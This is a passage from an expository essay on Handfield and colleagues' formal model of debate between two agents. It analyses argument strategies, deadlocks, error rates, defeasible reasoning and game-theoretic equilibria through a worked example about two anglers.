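|---|---|---|
| S+S- | 000 | Red, 1 |
| O+O- | 011 | Blue, 1 |
| S+S+ | 100, 010, 001 | None |
| S-S- | 100, 010, 001, 110, 101, 011 | Blue, 1/6 |
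| S-S+ | 110, 101, 011 | Blue, 1/3 |
| O+O+ | 001, 010 | None |
| O-O- | 000, 001, 010, 101, 110 | Red, 1/5 |
| O-O+ | 000, 100, 101, 110 | Red, 1/4 |
| S+O+ | 000, 100 | Red, 1/2 |
| S+O- | 000, 010, 001 | Red, 1/3 |
| S-O- | 001, 010, 011, 101, 110 | Blue, 1/5 |
| O+S+ | 011 | Blue, 1 |
| O+S- | 011, 001, 010 | Blue, 1/3 |
| O-S- | 000, 001, 010, 100, 101, 110 | Red, 1/6 |
| S-O+ | 001, 010, 100, 101, 110 | None |
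| O-S+ | 001, 010, 100, 101, 110 | None |

Very different strategies can produce the same argument. Red can refute Blue under six of the strategies, which differ in how likely Red is to pick the refuting argument. O+S+ looks as forceful as O+O- here only because Blue is nearly right. Its one alternative, an argument about the mill, would remove the truth.

The chance that an argument refutes its own speaker depends on the starting positions. Averaged over all 64 pairs, an opening S+S- argument does so with probability 7/8, and fails to refute the speaker only when the speaker already holds the true position. For an opening S+O+ or S+O- argument, the probability is 27/64, or about 0.42. Switching from S+S- to either of these roughly halves a debater's risk of having to change position on that turn.

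### Arguing against oneself

S+S- looks odd as a way of debating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes argumentation as producing and exchanging reasons to support claims, or to defend or challenge positions, and treats public dialogue as its typical form. An S+S- speaker defends nothing and challenges nobody else, so Red could do the same thing alone on the riverbank. People who notice that their own beliefs imply something they don't want to accept would usually change their minds before speaking, if they spoke at all.

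S+S- is best read as self-criticism in front of someone else. Handfield and colleagues describe these debaters as aiming to falsify their own position. A scientist does something similar when she tells a colleague that two of her results don't fit with a third and she can't see which is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia allows that people can argue with themselves, and reports a view on which reasoning is largely an internal version of arguing with others. On that view, an S+S- speaker does aloud what people usually do in private. Having a listener also matters, because an argument that removes 000 removes it for both Red and Blue, so Blue can't end up there later.

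This makes the strategy understandable, but speakers in the model criticize themselves more accurately than most people do. In a debate about ten propositions, a speaker with only one false belief can combine three opinions in 120 ways. In 84 of these, all three opinions are true, so an S+S- argument against the combination would rule out the truth, which isn't allowed in the model. The speaker can therefore question only the 36 combinations that contain the false belief. Real people don't have this restriction and can easily talk themselves out of three true beliefs.

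O+O- has the same effect on the other debater, and it is a far more familiar way of debating. Hitchcock shows in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* that "ad hominem" originally meant arguing from an opponent's own concessions, not personal attack. John Locke described it in 1689 as pressing a man "with consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions". Galileo used the term for arguments that start from premises that only the opponent accepts and reach a conclusion the opponent rejects. Such an argument fits O+O-, although an O+O- speaker may also accept the premises.

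Hitchcock considers this a legitimate way to argue, but one that proves little. The opponent can accept the conclusion, withdraw a concession or challenge the inference. The two-debater model rules out only the last response, so O+O- is a poor way for Red to convince Blue of any particular conclusion.

Red has to move when the draw picks Red to speak if both debaters use S+S-, and when it picks Blue if both use O+O-. The two draws are equally likely, so both pairs of strategies lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Readers who can't imagine two people refuting themselves can picture them refuting each other, and every result for the pair will still hold.

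## Which pairs find the truth and which stay in disagreement

Handfield and colleagues report that when no argument can rule out the truth, two S+S- debaters reach the highest collective accuracy at almost every debate length. (The paper has "almost all" in the main text but "all" in a caption.) Two O+O- debaters do equally well because both pairs lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities.

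The seventeen strategies form 153 different pairs, which Handfield and colleagues compare in four groups.

| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Reported collective accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At least one bold debater | 33 | Tends to be the highest |
| Two conservatives | 21 | Much lower |
| Two refuseniks | 6 | Much lower |
| At least one compromising debater, none bold | 75 | Ranges from strong to weak |

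The other 18 pairs, each a conservative with a refusenik, fall outside these groups. Handfield and colleagues use the same grouping to analyze agreement and again find that compromising strategies differ widely. Some bring debaters to agreement quickly, while others keep them in disagreement for a long time.

Almost half of all pairs are in the compromising group, so the group names leave a lot unexplained. Handfield and colleagues plot their averages as one curve per pair. The model's rules also determine where each debate can end, and working out these possible endings by hand for particular pairs shows why some find the truth and others don't.

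### From single turns to averages

Handfield and colleagues calculate the averages for three propositions with a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. A debate fits this description because the debaters choose their arguments based only on their current positions. Earlier arguments matter only through the positions they have removed.

A state of the debate therefore consists of the set of tenable positions, Red's position and Blue's position. The truth is always tenable. If *j* of the seven false positions are tenable too, each debater can hold any of *j* + 1 positions. There are C(7, *j*) ways to choose which *j* false positions remain, so the number of states is

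Σ C(7, *j*) (*j* + 1)² = 2,816, summing over *j* from 0 to 7.

For each pair of strategies, Handfield and colleagues compute the probability of going from any state to any other in one turn. These probabilities form a matrix, *M*. The debate starts in one of 64 states, each with probability 1/64. If the vector **y**₀ lists these starting probabilities, then **y**₀*M*ᵗ lists the probabilities after *t* turns. Weighting each possible length by its probability gives the probabilities of the final states:

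**y** = (1 − δ) Σ δᵗ **y**₀*M*ᵗ = (1 − δ) **y**₀ (*I* − δ*M*)⁻¹,

where *I* is the identity matrix. Expected accuracy is then the accuracy in each state multiplied by that state's probability and added up. Expected agreement works the same way. The results are exact, with no error from sampling.

A debate over four propositions would require about 2.5 million states. For four or more propositions, Handfield and colleagues simulate at least 200,000 debates for each pair of strategies and each value of δ. Since accuracy lies between 0 and 1, its average over that many debates has a standard error of at most about 0.001. The team uses these simulations to study which strategies debaters would choose. Their charts of accuracy and agreement by type of pair cover only debates over three propositions.

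A deadlock is an absorbing state, which LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* defines as a state that the process cannot leave. The textbook's example is a man who wanders at random along four blocks between his home and a bar, and stays at whichever he reaches first. If he starts at the corner nearest home, he ends up at home with probability 3/4. Where a debate gets stuck can likewise depend on both its starting point and chance. Unlike the man, debaters can't go back and forth indefinitely, because the state changes only when an argument removes another position. With three propositions, this can happen at most seven times. As δ approaches 1, a pair's average accuracy therefore approaches its average accuracy over the states in which it can get stuck.

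### Two debaters who argue against themselves

Suppose Red starts at 000, Blue starts at 011, the truth is 111, and both use S+S-. Each speaker removes the position they currently hold. One possible debate goes as follows.

| Turn | Speaker | Position removed | Red | Blue | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 000 | 011 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | Red | 000 | 100 | 011 | 1/2 | 0 |
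| 2 | Blue | 011 | 100 | 001 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | Red | 100 | 110 | 001 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | Blue | 001 | 110 | 101 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 5 | Red | 110 | 111 | 101 | 5/6 | 2/3 |
| 6 | Blue | 101 | 111 | 111 | 1 | 1 |

Red and Blue each change their minds three times. Each of Red's changes corrects a mistake. Blue has only one mistake to correct, which is about the mill, but first gives up a true belief about the trout, then corrects the mistake, and then returns to the true belief.

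Red's arguments help Blue by limiting where it can move. When Blue leaves 001 on turn 4, it can only go to 101, because Red has already removed 000 and Blue's own first argument has removed 011. On turn 6, Blue again has only one neighbouring position left, the truth, because Red has removed 100.

Other random choices would have produced a different route, but an uninterrupted debate between these two always ends at 111. An S+S- debater with a false position always has an argument against it, and can never return to that position after leaving it. Since the number of false positions is finite, the debater eventually runs out of them. The same reasoning applies to more than three propositions.

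This guarantee depends heavily on the ban on arguments against the truth. S+S- debaters abandon every position they can argue against, and the ban ensures that the true position is the only one they can't argue against, so they can settle on it without recognising that it is true.

The guarantee also takes time. At δ = 0.8, the probability that a debate lasts at least six turns is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26, so most such debates would end before reaching the last row of the table.

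The opening turn raises expected accuracy only slightly. An S+S- speaker starts at a false position with probability 7/8, and refuting it gains the speaker 1/7 of a true belief on average. With probability 7/64, both debaters start at the same false position, and the other debater gains as much. The expected gain is therefore 1/8 + 1/64 = 9/64 of a true belief across the pair's six beliefs, which raises expected accuracy from 0.5 to about 0.523. Expected agreement falls to about 0.488, because two debaters who shared a false position often move to different ones.

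Handfield and colleagues remark that bold strategies keep producing new arguments until only one position remains. This does not always hold when arguments are free of error. In the debate above, both debaters run out of arguments while 010 is still tenable, though neither holds it. If both had started at 111, neither would have spoken, and all eight positions would have remained. The debaters stop arguing when they reach the truth, whether or not they have removed every alternative. The remark comes from a discussion of mistaken arguments, and it fits debates with such arguments better, since a mistaken argument can refute even a debater who holds the truth.

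### Two debaters who defend their own opinions

Now suppose the same anglers both use S+S+. Red can remove 100, 010 and 001. Blue can remove 010 and 001, but not 111, because 111 is the truth.

Once these three positions are ruled out, the debate is deadlocked. Five positions remain tenable: 000, 011, 101, 110 and 111. Neither angler has changed position, and accuracy and agreement are both still 1/3. Neither was stubborn, since both accepted every argument they heard, but none of those arguments conflicted with what they believed.

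An S+S+ argument can refute only a debater who differs from the speaker on exactly one proposition, so it can change a mind in only 24 of the 64 pairs of starting positions. The refuted debater then moves either to the speaker's position or to one that differs from the speaker's on two propositions. In both cases, the two debaters can no longer refute each other with S+S+ arguments. A debate between two S+S+ debaters therefore produces at most one change of mind, however long it lasts.

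That change can make matters worse. Suppose Red starts at 111 and Blue at 011. When Red's argument refutes Blue, Blue may give up a true belief instead of its false one about the mill. Blue then has two mistakes instead of one, and S+S+ arguments can't correct either. In an uninterrupted debate from this start, Blue joins Red at the truth about 68 per cent of the time and otherwise ends up permanently with two mistakes.

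Averaged over all starting positions, an uninterrupted debate between two S+S+ debaters raises accuracy from 0.5 to about 0.520 and agreement to about 0.504. A single opening argument from an S+S- debater raises accuracy more.

Two refuseniks gain nothing, and their expected scores both stay at exactly 1/2. Two S+S+ debaters get almost the same results, even though they offer real reasons for views they actually hold.

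### Agreement on a falsehood

Two O+S+ debaters try to persuade each other, and they can refute each other much more often than two S+S+ debaters can.

Suppose Blue speaks first and uses Red's opinions about the mill and the water to argue that there are fewer trout. This refutes Red's position, 000. Red has a one in three chance of moving to 010 and so conceding the point about the trout. If Blue then makes the same kind of argument about the water, that refutes 010. Red moves to 011 or 110 with equal probability, because 000 has already been refuted.

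If Red moves to 011, the anglers agree completely. Red has learned everything Blue knew, and accuracy has risen from 1/3 to 2/3. But both still deny that the mill discharges waste, and they will never discover their mistake, because an O+S+ argument can now only support something both already believe. It might remove 001, a neighbour of their shared position, but not 011 itself.

The same happens at any false position, with any number of propositions. Once two O+S+ debaters agree about everything, the premises and conclusion of any argument they make match their shared position, so the argument cannot refute it. Their disagreement had kept the search going. In 7 of the 64 pairs of starting positions, the debaters already share a false position, so they never improve.

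Botting's gamblers agreed on a falsehood because they all accepted a bad inference. These anglers also settle on a falsehood, even though none of their arguments rules out the truth. They do so because their strategy doesn't let them make any argument that could test what they have in common.

Until two O+S+ debaters agree, at least one of them can always refute the other. An uninterrupted debate between them therefore always ends in complete agreement, but not always on the truth, so agreement alone doesn't measure how accurate their strategy is.

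### Disagreement that never ends

Suppose instead that Red holds 000, Blue holds 111, and both use S+O-. Because they disagree about everything, each can remove only the neighbours of their own position, which are 100, 010 and 001 for Red and 011, 101 and 110 for Blue.

If the debate lasts long enough, all six of these positions disappear and only 000 and 111 remain, with Red still at one and Blue at the other. Accuracy is 1/2 and agreement is 0, as at the start. Removing all six takes about 15 turns on average because speakers often repeat old arguments, but the anglers could not have changed their minds on any of those turns.

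The arguments have ruled out six of the seven false positions but have not corrected any beliefs. Refuting 000 would now bring Red to the truth, because 111 is the only other position left. But neither debater's strategy allows an argument against 000. If Red could switch to S+O+, Red's next argument would refute it.

Debaters who start with something in common can also become opposed in this way. In the earlier example, Red at 000 and Blue at 011 agree about the mill. If Red uses S+O- to argue against that shared opinion, Red has to change position and has a one in three chance of moving to 100. The anglers then disagree about everything, and always will under S+O-, even though 111 remains tenable.

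S+O- does have one advantage over O+S+. Two S+O- debaters who share a false position can still argue against it, because S+O- refutes the speaker when the argument concerns an opinion they share. More generally, any S+O- debater who holds a false position and shares at least one opinion with the other debater can refute themselves. Only two outcomes are therefore stable: both debaters reach the truth, or they disagree about everything. If *P* is the probability that they reach the truth in an uninterrupted debate, then

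expected accuracy = ½ + ½ *P*, and expected agreement = *P*.

*P* can't exceed 7/8, because one pair of starting positions in eight is completely opposed from the outset.

### Where each kind of debate gets stuck

The same reasoning works for any two debaters who share a strategy. The next table gives the results for three propositions, based on which positions each strategy can remove.

| Both debaters use | Where an uninterrupted debate leaves them |
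|---|---|
| S+S- or O+O- | At the truth |
| S+O+, O+S+, S-O- or O-S- | In complete agreement, on the truth or on a falsehood |
| S+O- or O+S- | At the truth, or disagreeing about everything |
| S-S- or O-O- | In complete agreement, on the truth or on a falsehood, or disagreeing about everything |
| S-S+ or O-O+ | Disagreeing about one proposition at most |
| S+S+ or O+O+ | Where they started, apart from at most one change of mind |
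| S-O+ or O-S+ | Where they started |

Compromising strategies vary so much because they deadlock in different ways. Four of them always produce agreement if the debate is long enough. The other two, S+O- and O+S-, can turn partial agreement into complete opposition. This fits Handfield and colleagues' report that some compromising strategies settle disagreements quickly and others prolong them.

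The conservative strategies differ too. Two S-S+ debaters can refute each other whenever they disagree about two or three propositions, so they end up close together. But they can't settle a disagreement about a single proposition, even if one of them has all three right. If Red is at 111 and Blue is at 011, Red's S-S+ arguments can remove only positions that differ from 111 on at least two propositions, so Blue stays wrong about the mill and the pair's accuracy stays at 5/6. From the same start, two S+S+ debaters both end at the truth about 68 per cent of the time, but they can't reduce a larger disagreement. Handfield and colleagues nevertheless put both pairs in the same group.

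### What one S+S- debater can do for another

An S+S- debater reaches the truth in any uninterrupted debate, whatever the partner's strategy, unless the partner chooses Exit. The partner has no such guarantee. Once the S+S- debater is at 111, they have no arguments left, so any further progress depends on the partner's own arguments.

Suppose Red uses S+S- and Blue uses the refusenik strategy S-O+. Red might move from 000 to 100, then 110, then 111, while Blue stays at 011. Blue's arguments can then remove every other false position, leaving only 011 and 111. Blue would move to the truth if 011 were refuted, but that never happens, so accuracy stays at 5/6 and agreement at 2/3. Red could have moved Blue only by accident, by holding 011 at the same time as Blue and then arguing against it.

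If Blue uses S+O+ instead, Blue can refute 011 by arguing for Red's opinion about the mill. Blue may make further mistakes before reaching 111, but as long as the two disagree about anything, Blue has another argument against Blue's own position, so an uninterrupted debate ends with both at the truth. Handfield and colleagues report that replacing one of two S+S- debaters with an S+O+ debater reduces accuracy only modestly. They also find that debaters who dislike changing their minds may be tempted to make that switch.

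S+O+ works much better when paired with S+S- than with another S+O+ debater. Two S+O+ debaters can get stuck on a false position they share, but an S+S- debater will argue against any false position, including one it shares with its partner.

In an uninterrupted debate about three propositions, the partner of an S+S- debater is certain to reach the truth only by using S+S-, S+O+ or O-S-. With any other strategy, the partner can get stuck at a false position. An O-O+ debater, for example, can get stuck with one mistake left to correct.

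Even when S+S- is paired with O+O-, the other bold strategy, the two debaters may not both reach the truth. If Red uses S+S- and Blue uses O+O-, every argument from either side targets Red's position, so Blue changes position only when an argument refutes one they both hold. Red always reaches the truth eventually, but Blue's expected number of true beliefs rises only from 1.5 to about 1.95 out of three. In an uninterrupted debate, the pair's expected accuracy is about 0.83 and its expected agreement about 0.65, while two S+S- debaters reach 1 on both measures. The arguments remove every false position in only one debate in eight.

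A pair with two bold members can do worse than a pair with one if all the criticism falls on the same person. A bold debater's worst partner is one who uses Exit, which leaves expected accuracy at 1/2.

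## What happens when mistaken arguments are accepted

Two S+S- debaters always reach the truth in an uninterrupted debate, but only because the model forbids every argument that would lead them away from it. Handfield and colleagues relax this ban with an error rate, α, from 0 to 1. At α = 0 the ban still holds. At higher values, debaters sometimes make arguments that rule out the true position, and both accept the result. The model treats honest mistakes and deliberate deception alike.

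### The error rate

The effect of α depends on which arguments the speaker's strategy allows at that moment.

- If all of them are valid, the speaker picks one at random, as before.
- If some are valid and some are not, the speaker still picks at random, but the invalid ones count for less. Valid arguments have weight 1 and invalid ones have weight α.
- If none are valid, the speaker passes with probability 1 − α and makes an invalid argument with probability α.

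Suppose Blue is at 011 and uses S+S+. Blue can support any one of its three opinions with the other two, which would remove 111, 001 or 010. The argument that removes 111 is "there are fewer trout and the water is warmer, so the mill discharges nothing". At α = 0.1, Blue makes this argument with probability 0.1/2.1, or about 5 per cent. (One could also read the supplement's formula as giving weight α to the invalid arguments as a group, which would make the probability about 9 per cent.) If Red holds 111 at the time, Red has to give up a true belief.

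After that, neither angler can ever hold all three true beliefs, because a position that has been ruled out stays ruled out. But if a neighbouring position is tenable, a debater refuted at 111 moves there and keeps two of the three true beliefs. In a debate about ten propositions, the same move keeps nine of the ten. Collective accuracy is therefore still useful after the true position has been ruled out.

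### Finding the truth and losing it again

An S+S- debater at 111 has only invalid arguments left. At α = 0.1, the debater makes one on a tenth of their own turns, so they lose the truth after an average of ten of those turns, if nothing else removes it first. If both debaters are at 111, either can make the mistake, so the average is ten turns of the debate, counting both debaters' turns.

In the six-turn debate between two S+S- anglers, Red and Blue moved from 000 and 011 to the truth, and 010 was the only other position left tenable. If the debate continues and one of them makes a mistaken argument, both must move to 010. Their accuracy then drops from 1 to 1/3, its level before the debate began. They still agree perfectly, so neither would see any sign of the mistake in the other's views. The drop is so large because their earlier, valid arguments had removed all three positions next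 to the truth.

Errors do much less harm early in a debate, because few debaters have found the truth yet. For two S+S- debaters, the average gain from the opening turn falls from 9/64 of a true belief to (1 − α) × 9/64, a drop of only 10% when α = 0.1.

When Red uses S+S- and Blue uses O+O-, every argument targets Red's position, so the debate is simple enough to follow turn by turn. The table shows Red's expected number of true beliefs, out of three, from a random start.

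| Turns taken | No errors | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.63 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 2.13 | 2.02 |
| 5 | 2.59 | 2.31 |
| 7 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 2.23 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 1.75 |
| 30 | 3.00 | 1.59 |

With errors, Red does best after seven turns and then slides back towards 1.5, its score from guessing, because it leaves every position in turn, including the true one, until only one remains. The error rate affects how long Red stays at 111, but not the order in which it visits the positions. Since Red started at random, the last position is equally likely to be any of the eight.

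Blue ends up there too, because no other position is tenable. In an uninterrupted debate, this pair therefore finishes in complete agreement with an expected accuracy of exactly 1/2 for any α above 0, compared with about 0.83 without errors. A lower error rate only delays the decline.

Most debates stop long before that. Without errors, increasing the average debate from four turns (δ = 0.8) to 99 (δ = 0.99) raises the number of true beliefs Red finishes with from 2.17 to 2.94. With α = 0.1, the same increase lowers it from 1.93 to 1.62.

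### Why deadlock can protect accuracy

Handfield and colleagues find a similar reversal for two S+S- debaters. Once errors are possible, less argumentative pairs overtake them in long debates. Their explanation is that bold strategies keep producing arguments until one position is left, while other strategies can reach a deadlock. If every further argument might remove the truth, it is better to stop at some point than to carry on. (The same risk makes refusing to debate more attractive, which matters for the choice of strategy.)

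Only some deadlocks give this protection. Two S+S- debaters at 111 are deadlocked in the error-free model only because invalid arguments are banned, so the deadlock doesn't protect them once errors are possible. Two S+O- debaters at 111 have the same weakness, since S+O- refutes the speaker whenever the two agree about the conclusion.

Two O+S+ debaters at 111 will not lose a true belief, however long they argue and whatever the error rate, because their strategy includes no arguments against a position they share.

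Deadlock protects a false shared position as strongly as a true one, so its value depends on how accurate the debaters' position was when they reached deadlock.

Accepting mistaken arguments changes very little for two S+S+ debaters. At α = 0.1, their accuracy in an uninterrupted debate falls from about 0.520 to about 0.515, which is still higher than the 1/2 that S+S- and O+O- end up with. This is hardly a reason to recommend S+S+, because its debaters stay ahead by having very little accuracy above 1/2 to lose and few ways to lose it.

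A time limit would improve accuracy more than arguing timidly would. If the debate between S+S- Red and O+O- Blue stopped after seven turns, Red would have 2.5 true beliefs on average at α = 0.1, an individual accuracy of 0.83. But the best time to stop depends on the error rate and the number of propositions, and a debater at 111, where all three beliefs are true, cannot tell that it should stay there.

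### Catching mistakes and taking them back

Red and Blue accept every argument either of them makes, so a second person gives no protection against the first one's errors. Real listeners are often more critical. *An Agent-Based Model of MySide Bias in Scientific Debates* (Dupuis de Tarlé, Michelini and colleagues, 2024) simulated scientists who tend to produce arguments for their own side. This bias made their communities less successful, but a shared filter on weak arguments reduced the damage.

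Their filter dealt with bias, but a similar one could reduce random error. If the listener caught four out of five mistaken arguments, an error rate of 0.1 would in effect fall to 0.02. An S+S- debater at the truth would then stay there for an average of 50 of their own turns instead of ten. That is a large improvement for most debates, though in an endless one the debater would still eventually leave the truth.

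The deeper problem is that the debaters can't withdraw a mistake once they have accepted it. Handfield and colleagues use classical logic instead of defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn an earlier inference. This simplification does little harm in the error-free model, since no accepted argument has ruled out the truth. With errors, a single mistaken argument can rule out the truth for good, and the decline in the table depends on this simplification.

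Kopecky suggests reading the arguments in Betz-type models as default inferences, which hold in normal circumstances, so that the models cover everyday reasoning as well as strict deduction. This reading makes it more plausible that debaters would accept so many arguments, but less plausible that they would never retract one, since defaults allow exceptions.

The standard formal account of such reasoning is *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995). It leaves out the content of arguments and considers only which ones attack which. An argument is acceptable relative to a set of arguments if that set attacks every argument that attacks it. A cautious reasoner can start with the unattacked arguments, add any that are acceptable relative to those, and repeat until there are no more to add. Dung calls the result the grounded extension.

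Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues use an imagined exchange about continental drift to illustrate reinstatement, logicians' term for the recovery of a defeated argument. Alfred Wegener argues that the continents fit together like a jigsaw puzzle, so they must have drifted apart. A critic replies that the edges don't really match. Wegener answers that erosion caused the differences. Nobody has attacked the erosion argument, so we accept it. It defeats the critic's objection, which makes the jigsaw argument acceptable again.

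The anglers could recover in the same way. Suppose Blue argued that the mill discharges nothing because a hot summer explains both the warm water and the missing trout. If Red later shows that the summer was cool, Blue's argument fails, and 111 becomes tenable again.

This alone would not change anyone's mind, because debaters in the model move only when an argument refutes their position. Two S+S- debaters stuck at 010 would now have an argument against it, and both would move to 111 on their next turn. Two O+S+ debaters who agreed on 010 would stay there, since neither can argue against a position they share. The ability to correct errors would therefore favour bold debaters and could cancel the advantage that less argumentative pairs have in long debates.

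The effect of accepting a mistaken argument would depend on how quickly the debaters found the mistake. As a rough guide, suppose that debaters who hold the truth lose it on a tenth of turns. On each later turn they repair the mistake with probability *c*, which returns them to the truth at once. In the long run they hold the truth for a share *c*/(*c* + 0.1) of the time, which is three quarters if *c* is 0.3 but only one eleventh if *c* is 0.01. Real recoveries would be slower, because the debaters might have moved further from the truth before finding the mistake.

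Taking arguments back can also cause problems. The proof that S+S- debaters reach the truth relies on refuted positions staying refuted. If someone could successfully attack a good argument, the false position it removed would return, and the debaters might keep returning to the same positions. They would lose their guarantee of finding the truth, even if there were no arguments against it. According to *Intuitions and the modelling of defeasible reasoning*, Horty rejects this kind of return, called reinstatement, in cases where all three arguments conflict over their final conclusions.

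Two arguments can also attack each other and end in a standoff. In a well-known example, one argument is that Richard Nixon was a Quaker and therefore a pacifist, and the other is that he was a Republican and therefore not a pacifist. The grounded extension is empty, so a cautious reasoner accepts neither argument, but a bolder one may adopt either. If Red and Blue took different sides in a standoff involving an argument against 111, one of them would consider the position tenable and the other would not. The two-debater model can't represent this, since it gives both debaters the same set of tenable positions and assumes each has an opinion on everything.

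Reasoners could also respond to refutation more slowly. In *Epistemic Effects of Scientific Interaction*, Borg, Frey and colleagues (2018) used Dung's framework to simulate scientists. When a scientist finds an attack on their hypothesis, they look for a counterargument to defend it. They move to a rival theory only when their own has too few defended arguments compared with the best one. Borg and colleagues want to keep scientists from giving up a good line of research too early, as an angler does who abandons 111 at the first mistaken argument. But an angler at 010 would look just as hard for a defence, so the same patience would also slow the correction of false beliefs.

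## Why debaters may choose strategies that find less truth

Two S+S- debaters find the most truth when arguments are free of error, but they also have to change their minds often, and real people may not want to. Handfield and colleagues therefore give each debater a payoff that rewards true beliefs and charges for changes of mind:

*u* = *w* · *v* − *d*.

Here *v* is the number of true beliefs the debater holds when the debate ends, and *d* is the number of times they changed an opinion during it. The truth weight, *w*, is how many changes of mind the debater would accept for one more true belief. Dropping an opinion and later taking it up again adds two to *d*. A true belief that the debater gains and then loses does not count toward *v*.

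### When a debate is worth the trouble

In the six-turn debate between two S+S- anglers, Red moved to the truth from 000 and Blue from 011, each with three changes of mind, so both get 3*w* − 3. If both had used S+S+, they would have deadlocked where they started, giving Red 0 and Blue 2*w*. Red therefore does better with S+S- when *w* exceeds 1, but Blue does better only when *w* exceeds 3. At *w* = 2, for example, both get 3 with S+S-, but Blue would get 4 from the deadlock.

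Blue could fairly complain about the route, since two of Blue's three changes were giving up a true belief about the trout and then getting it back. A perfectly considerate partner would remove every false position except Blue's own before refuting 011. Blue would then move straight to the truth and receive 3*w* − 1, which is more than the deadlock gives for any *w* above 1. Handfield and colleagues treat this partner as the limiting case of cooperation, since none of the seventeen strategies lets a debater choose targets so precisely. The plan also takes time, so if the debate is likely to end soon, someone who cares a lot about truth may prefer a partner who attacks their position at once.

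Debaters in the model choose their strategies before they know where either will start, so they compare average outcomes. If either chooses Exit, both keep their random starting positions and expect *w* · *n*/2, or 1.5*w* with three propositions. The next table compares this with what a debater expects when bearing all the criticism, as S+S- Red does against O+O- Blue.

| Length of debate | True beliefs gained | Changes of mind | Debating beats Exit if *w* exceeds |
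|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one turn | 0.13 | 0.88 | 7.0 |
| δ = 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 4.0 |
| δ = 0.8 | 0.67 | 1.93 | 2.9 |
| δ = 0.9 | 1.00 | 2.62 | 2.6 |
| No interruption | 1.50 | 3.56 | 2.4 |

A first refutation causes seven changes of mind per true belief gained, but later ones cause fewer per true belief. Someone with a truth weight of 3 should therefore turn down a short debate and accept a long one, even though the long one will cause more changes of mind in total.

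### Equilibria and dilemmas

Handfield and colleagues predict which strategies debaters would choose by looking for Nash equilibria. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither debater could get a higher payoff by switching strategies while the other does not.

Mutual Exit always passes this test, even if both debaters care a great deal about truth and would gain from talking. If Blue refuses to debate, the debate ends whatever Red has chosen, so Red gets 1.5*w* from every strategy and has no reason to switch. The same holds for Blue if Red refuses.

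That is an extreme case of a collective action problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* defines this as a situation in which everyone is better off if all do something than if nobody does, but conflicting interests risk producing an outcome that is worse for all. When two people each choose between "cooperate" and "defect", such problems come in three kinds.

- In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting pays more whatever the other person does, so both defect, although both would be better off cooperating.
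- In a stag hunt, each does best by matching the other. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter whose partner goes after hares should do the same.
- In a snowdrift game, each does best by doing the opposite of the other. Two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift would each rather let the other shovel, but either would shovel alone sooner than stay stuck.

Handfield and colleagues use a formal test for cooperation in debate. Strategies C and D form a cooperate-defect pair if two debaters who both use C each get a higher payoff than two who both use D, and if a partner's switch from D to C never lowers a debater's payoff and raises it in at least one case. The pair is a cooperative dilemma if, in addition, C belongs to a strategy pair with the highest possible average payoff and D appears in an equilibrium with a lower average payoff.

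They find many such dilemmas. These are their examples at δ = 0.8.

| *w* | Highest average payoff | Equilibria without randomising | Dilemmas (cooperate v. defect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | S-O- with S-O-, or O-S- with O-S- | Exit with Exit; Exit with S+S+ | Prisoner's dilemma: S-O- v. S+S+ |
| 3.5 | S-O- with O+O-, or O-S- with S+S- | Exit with Exit; S+S- with S+O+ | Stag hunt: S-O- v. S+O+. Snowdrift: O+O- or S+S- v. S+O+ |
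| 4.5 | O+O- with O+S+, or S+S- with S+O+ | Exit with Exit; S+S- with S+O+ | Snowdrift: O+O- or S+S- v. S+O+ |
| 9.5 | O+O- with O+O-, or S+S- with S+S- | Exit with Exit; S+S- with S+S- | None |

The second column always has two entries because swapping S and O in both debaters' strategies doesn't change the outcomes. For example, two S+S- debaters get the same outcomes as two O+O- debaters.

At *w* = 2.5, two S-O- debaters would do better than two people who refuse to talk, but no equilibrium contains S-O-. A debater does better with S+S+ whether the other uses S-O- or S+S+. Neither strategy can change its own user's mind, so the advantage of S+S+ must come indirectly, through its effect on the tenable positions and on the partner. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only when these two strategies are the only options. When debaters can also choose Exit, S+S+ appears in equilibrium only if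 the other person refuses to debate.

At 3.5, pairing an S+S- debater with an S+O+ debater becomes an equilibrium, so some real debate occurs. Their average payoff is still below the maximum, which requires an S+S- debater to face one who uses the gentler O-S- strategy.

In the row for 4.5, the S+S- and S+O+ pair is now both an equilibrium and a pair with the highest average payoff, so debaters who settle on it lose nothing by their own standards. Handfield and colleagues still class the situation as a snowdrift dilemma. Their definition requires an equilibrium in which at least one debater uses S+O+ and the average payoff is too low, but the table shows no such equilibrium. The most likely candidate is one in which both debaters randomise between the two strategies, since the table leaves out equilibria of that kind. Debaters may end up there if they can't settle who will use which strategy.

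An observer who counts only true beliefs would prefer two S+S- debaters, the most accurate pair, to the equilibrium in the same row. At 4.5, the equilibrium pair reaches fewer true beliefs than it could, but its average payoff is no lower, because the extra true beliefs would require more changes of mind than the debaters think they are worth. At 9.5, the observer and the debaters prefer the same outcome.

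Two O+O- debaters would do just as well, at 9.5, but that pair is not an equilibrium. Under O+O-, the partner decides how much criticism a debater receives. A debater who wants more criticism can switch to S+S- and be refuted on their own turns as well as on the partner's.

### How S+O+ free-rides

An S+S- debater's arguments remove false positions for the partner too. An S+O+ partner gets that benefit with less risk to their own position, since an opening S+O+ argument is only about half as likely as an S+S- one to change the speaker's mind.

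The benefit of free-riding takes time to appear. On the opening turn, an S+O+ speaker gains only 1/24 of a true belief on average, with about ten changes of mind for each true belief gained, compared with seven for S+S-. S+O+ does worse because a debater with only one mistake has fewer valid arguments to choose from, and is therefore more likely to pick the one that refutes them. A first refutation leaves these debaters worse off. If the debate lasted one turn, the speaker would do better with S+S- than with S+O+ at any *w* above about 5.4. In a longer debate, the free rider can benefit because the partner's earlier arguments have removed false positions.

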